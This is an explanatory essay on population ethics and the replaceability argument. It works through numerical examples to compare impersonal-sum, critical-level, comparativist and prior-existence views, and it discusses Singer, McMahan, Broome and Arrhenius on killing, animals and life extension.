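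An *impersonal* sum counts benefits without regard to who gets them. Over the next thirty years, replacing Vera with a newborn doesn't change this sum, because either of them would get 30 rewards. Replacing Otto lowers it by 60, because he would get 60 rewards when he finishes his project in twenty years, while a newborn would be only halfway through a new project after thirty years and would have received none.

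The loss of 60 depends on stopping the count after thirty years. If the lives follow one another endlessly, projects in Otto's place end in years 20, 80, 140 and so on if he lives, and in years 60, 120, 180 and so on if he doesn't. Replacing him makes the running total 60 lower than it would have been for forty years out of every sixty, and makes no difference to it for the other twenty. The average loss is therefore 40, which is the value of the forty years that someone has to put in again.

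Otto's own loss is separate from any loss in the impersonal sum. In *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, McMahan imagines that his own body is painlessly destroyed and a perfect replica is created at the same moment. On Parfit's view this would be as good for McMahan as surviving, but McMahan thinks it would leave him no self-interested reason to care about the future. A replica of Otto could finish the project on time, so the impersonal sum would be no lower, even if McMahan is right and Otto has lost everything.

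The result also depends on whether a successor was coming anyway. If nobody would otherwise follow Vera, replacing her increases the impersonal sum, because she has 20 rewards left and a newborn would have 60. On the same assumption, Otto's place would yield 60 rewards whether or not he was replaced, but replacing him would delay them.

### Changing the rule

The table gives the cost of replacing each of them in the endless sequence under five rules. It assumes that both want to live to sixty, with a strength of 15, and that Vera has just had this year's reward. The wish to live affects only the two rows that mention it.

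| Rule | Replacing Vera | Replacing Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal sum | 0 | 40 |
| Impersonal sum, minus the frustrated wish to live | 15 | 55 |
| Impersonal sum, minus a charge of 30 for each new life | 10 | 50 |
| Debits only, including the wish to live | 15 | 75 |
| Only those who exist anyway | 20 | 60 |

On the debit view, the newborn's satisfactions add nothing, and neither would rewards that Vera does not yet want. The preferences that death leaves unsatisfied are mainly what matter, and they include Otto's preference to complete his project. On the other four rules, the difference between Otto and Vera is the forty years he has spent on the project.

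How much the wish to live protects people depends on exactly what they want. If Vera and all her successors simply want not to die, death frustrates that wish whenever it comes. Killing her brings each frustration forward by twenty years, so the average loss is 5 instead of 15.

The harm that Chappell sees in thwarting people's plans works similarly. It could outweigh the gain from replacing someone in the prime of life with a slightly happier person, but perhaps not a large gain. Even with a penalty of 15, replacing Vera would be an improvement if her successors' lives were sufficiently better than hers.

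### A charge for each new life

*Critical-level* theories deduct a fixed amount for every life. In John Broome's version, as Bykvist (2007) describes it, we add up the well-being in each life, subtract the critical level, and add the results for everyone. Creating a life exactly at that level is neither better nor worse than not creating it, so Broome calls the level the *neutral level for existence*. It is higher than the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, describes it as vague but positive. Broome says in *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), a chapter of his *Weighing Lives*, that there must be a single neutral level, which conflicts with the common intuition that adding people to the world is generally neutral.

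As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains Broome's view, each of us begins life with a "debt" of well-being, which we gradually repay. Unlike in Singer's debit view, the debt is fixed, so a person who repays it can go on to make a positive contribution.

In the example, replacing Vera causes a loss because the next charge of 30 falls due twenty years early. The loss is greater when the victim is younger, and would average 25 if Vera were replaced at ten but only 5 at fifty. The loss from Otto's invested years instead grows with age, from 10 at ten to 50 at fifty.

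Because of the charge, it also matters whether a life is new. Thornley imagines that Mina can create either a duplicate of Tut, who will live a good life, or Bukayo, an entirely new person whose life will be slightly better. Creating Bukayo gives the higher impersonal total. On a critical-level theory, creating the duplicate may be better if he counts as Tut resuming his life, because there is then no second charge.

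### Longer lives or more lives

In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius (2008) compares extending lives with replacing them in a case without killing or unfinished projects. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion do the same. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year of every life is equally good, so total welfare is the same. Many theories imply that the outcomes are equally good, but many people prefer the longer lives.

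A critical-level theory supports them. If *n* people live the longer lives, *w* is the welfare in 100 years and *k* is the critical level, the two outcomes are worth:

more lives = 2*n*(*w* − *k*)

longer lives = *n*(2*w* − *k*)

The longer lives are better by *nk*, one charge for each person whom nobody had to create.

Broome's example is a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another baby. Arrhenius argues that a critical-level theory gives the answer most people want only if the level is very high. Suppose the existing child will have eighty very good years if the couple have no other children, but only forty-one if they have a baby, who will have eighty. Even with a critical level of forty very good years, having the baby is better on this theory, because the two lives contribute 40 + 1 years above that level and the single life contributes 40.

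A level this high has disturbing results in other cases. A life of thirty very good years would count as −10, and six such lives as −60. A life of suffering as bad as ten very good years are good would count as −50. It would then be better to add the one person who suffers than the six who have good lives, a result Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. The theory also implies that it is better to concentrate suffering in fewer, longer lives, because the charge is then subtracted fewer times.

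Arrhenius thinks the theory leaves out the reason people want to extend the child's life, which is that we should not make someone worse off when this benefits nobody else. He tests this with a second version of the couple's choice. They will have another child either way, but their choice determines which new child is born, and only one of the two children can have a long life. Nobody is worse off than they could have been if the existing child has the long life, but the existing child is worse off if the new child has it. The critical-level theory ranks the two outcomes equally, since the number of lives and the total welfare are the same. Bykvist, whom Arrhenius cites, suspects that our reaction to the couple also reflects the special duties of parents, which tell us little about which outcome is better.

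### Counting what people could have had

Arrhenius next considers *comparativism*, the view that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. We add up everyone's welfare and subtract something for these losses. Only someone who exists in both outcomes can suffer such a loss, so never being born doesn't count as one. If we subtract an extra 1 for each unit of welfare lost, replacing Vera lowers the outcome's value by 20 instead of 0, and replacing Otto lowers it by 100 instead of 40.

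This fits the thought about pointless harm, but enough new people can still outweigh the loss. Arrhenius compares two outcomes. In the first, ten existing people have long lives worth 10 each, for a total of 100. In the second, those ten people have short lives worth 1 each, and so do two hundred others, for a total of 210. Subtracting the 9 that each of the original ten loses leaves 120, so the second outcome still counts as better.

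Giving these losses absolute priority would prevent that result, but it would make tiny losses decisive. Suppose we can spare one existing person a pinprick only by bringing about a vast future population whose lives are barely worth living, instead of a different population of the same size with excellent lives. Comparativism would then require us to spare the person the pinprick. Arrhenius concludes that the view either gives existing people weak protection or has unacceptable results.

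In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) also finds that the literature has no fully compelling defence of the preference for longer lives, and offers a new one that covers persons, animals and humanity as a whole.

### Counting only those who exist anyway

*Prior-existence* views count only effects on individuals who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. Jan Narveson described himself as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The existence of the newborns who replace Vera and Otto depends on what we do, so these views don't count their welfare, and the loss from each death is the welfare the victim would still have had.

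These views give the strongest protection against replacement, because they imply that no number of happy newborns can make up for any loss. As McMahan explains, their reasoning is that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. But the same reasoning leaves no objection, on the child's behalf, to creating a miserable child, which is why McMahan and Singer both reject these views.

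Singer also objects to the prior-existence view with an example about climate policy. Suppose we keep burning cheap fossil fuels, which makes life slightly better for us and our grandchildren but much worse for people several centuries from now. Changing the policy would change who meets whom, and so who is born. The people in the hotter future would owe their existence to our choice, and if their lives were still worth living, the policy would not have made them worse off. On a prior-existence view, then, there is nothing wrong with the policy. Singer thinks it is clearly wrong, and concludes that we have to compare the lives of those who will exist with the lives of others who might have existed.

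### Beings that do not want to go on living

The debate about replacement began with farm animals. In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon starts its history with Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that we are better off for eating animals and that they are no worse off for being dead. In 1896 Leslie Stephen argued that pigs have the strongest interest in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be no pigs. Henry Salt replied that we cannot call existence better for an animal than never existing, since an animal must exist before anything can be good or bad for it. Singer agreed with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975) but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*.

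Singer came to think that replaceability holds for beings that are conscious but not self-conscious. They have experiences but no idea of themselves as existing over time, so they cannot want to live until next year. In this they resemble Vera without her wish to live to sixty. When such an animal falls asleep, it has no plans for the next day, and when it wakes, it does not know that it existed before. Singer argues that painlessly killing a group of these animals in their sleep and creating a similar group would be the same, from the animals' point of view, as the first group waking up.

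Peter Singer compares beings that are not self-aware to receptacles. Breaking one doesn't matter if we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. He adds that we should not take the image too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist outside a conscious being. A self-aware being, by contrast, has its own life to lead, and its death frustrates wishes that a newborn's pleasures do not satisfy.

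The claim excludes animals on factory farms, whose lives Singer thinks are more of a burden than a benefit to them, but it includes human beings at a similar mental level. Singer imagines parents who have a clone of each child, genetically modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until doctors painlessly kill them for their organs. Anyone who defends eating happy pigs because the pigs would not otherwise have existed would have to accept the same defence of the organ bank, unless they favour humans simply for being human. McMahan notes that people vilified Singer mainly for extending the claim to fetuses and newborn babies.

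According to Delon, R. M. Hare held that raising happy animals and then killing them for food is required, not just permissible, when it produces the best balance of satisfied preferences.

### Two mothers

Singer supports replaceability with Parfit's *non-identity problem*, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. A harmless pill would cure it. Another woman is about to conceive and learns that any child she conceives within three months will have the same defect, but incurably. If she waits, she will have a different child without the defect. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Parfit and Singer think they act equally wrongly, although only the first makes her child worse off than that child could have been.

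A benefit to someone we create may matter as much as the same benefit to someone who already exists. Singer infers that if it does, we are a step closer to accepting replaceability, because a new animal's good life might make up for the loss of the animal it replaces.

McMahan replies that the inference goes too far. Both mothers face what Parfit called a *same number choice*, because one child will exist whatever they do. Replacement is a *different number choice*, between leaving an individual alive and killing it to create another. To show that this difference may matter, McMahan compares two choices:

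- **Same number:** We can save a sixty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, or ensure that a person who lives to eighty comes into existence instead of a different person who would live to sixty. Twenty years are at stake either way, and Parfit holds that the two reasons are equally strong.
- **Different number:** We can save a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, or create an additional person who will live to sixty. Sixty years are at stake either way, but it is hard to believe that the reason to create someone is as strong as the reason to save a life.

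Parfit never claimed that it was. He did not even infer from his view of same-number choices that we have a reason to create a happy person rather than nobody.

McMahan also finds a conflict within Singer's position. Singer puts satisfying existing people's preferences ahead of impersonal goods. On that view, we have more reason to give an existing person a benefit they want than to ensure that a better-off child exists instead of a worse-off one. Parfit thinks the two reasons are equally strong. Singer can still use the case of the two mothers against prior-existence views, but the case doesn't show that a new life makes up for a death.

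### Weak interests, strong interests and large numbers

McMahan nevertheless thinks that some human beings are replaceable. Many people believe that a woman whose fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of poor quality has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive again. McMahan argues that anyone who accepts this about a late-term fetus should also accept it about a premature baby who is less developed.

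McMahan's explanation starts from the weak interest in living that he ascribes to a fetus or newborn, which is barely connected to the person it would become. We also have an impersonal reason to create someone who will have a good life. He holds that a reason based on an existing interest is stronger than an impersonal reason to produce the same benefit. A newborn therefore has more protection than on Singer's view, but the prospect of another child with a much better life can override its weak interest if only one of the two can live. A person's interest in living is normally far stronger, so the prospect of one better-off replacement will almost never override it.

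As with Singer's mixed theory, this protection fails when the numbers are large enough, unless something else supports it. Suppose we give Otto's remaining 60 units twenty times the weight of a newborn's, so his death counts as a loss of 1,200. If his death were necessary for twenty-one additional people to exist, each with a life worth 60, they would add 1,260, and killing him would produce the better result. Raising the weight to a thousand would only raise the number of newborns required. McMahan says this is one reason he cannot accept any form of utilitarianism. Only the prior-existence version rules out replacement altogether, and he rejects it because of the miserable child.

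### The cost of a death and the wrong of a killing

McMahan's solution is to accept *constraints*, rules against harming or killing people even when doing so would produce a better result. They protect anyone who has done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. He does not think these constraints are absolute, so replacing a person could be permissible in extreme circumstances, but he expects such circumstances will never arise. He thinks the strength of a constraint depends on the individual's moral status, which depends on their psychological capacities. He can therefore hold that fetuses, newborns and some animals are replaceable while persons are not.

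A constraint against killing explains why it is wrong to kill Vera even if the impersonal sum is right and her death causes no overall loss of welfare. McMahan gives the example of a man who has one day left to live and will spend it lying in bed. He loses very little if someone kills him, yet the killing seems seriously wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. If the wrongness of killing depended on how much welfare was lost, killing Otto at fifty-nine would be far worse than killing Vera at the same age. But they have the same right not to be killed, even if his death is the greater loss.

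Chappell tries to explain part of this respect without leaving utilitarianism. He imagines Connie, who has enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake and should feel torn, because each person's welfare matters separately, even if both matter equally. On this version of utilitarianism, a newborn's good life can outweigh what Vera loses but cannot substitute for it. This affects how we should regard her death, but it does not rule out killing her when the gains outweigh her loss.

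Constraints on killing are less helpful in deciding whether to fund treatments that extend life, because a government that declines to fund them kills nobody. The campaigner Aubrey de Grey claims that there is no moral difference between shortening a life and failing to extend it, which Arrhenius calls especially controversial. If there is a difference, the choice depends largely on the value of longer lives compared with more lives. In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think a society is better because the same amount of life is divided among fewer people, and concludes that countries such as the United States and Britain are not justified in spending health-care money on extending the normal lifespan.

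The impersonal sum implies that for lives like Vera's, but the implication is less convincing if each new person has to start again. Suppose everyone needs twenty years of preparation before they can achieve anything they care about. Two lives of sixty years then contain eighty years for achievement, while one life of 120 years contains a hundred. The longer life is better by the value of those extra twenty years, unless the years of preparation are just as good for the person as the years of achievement.
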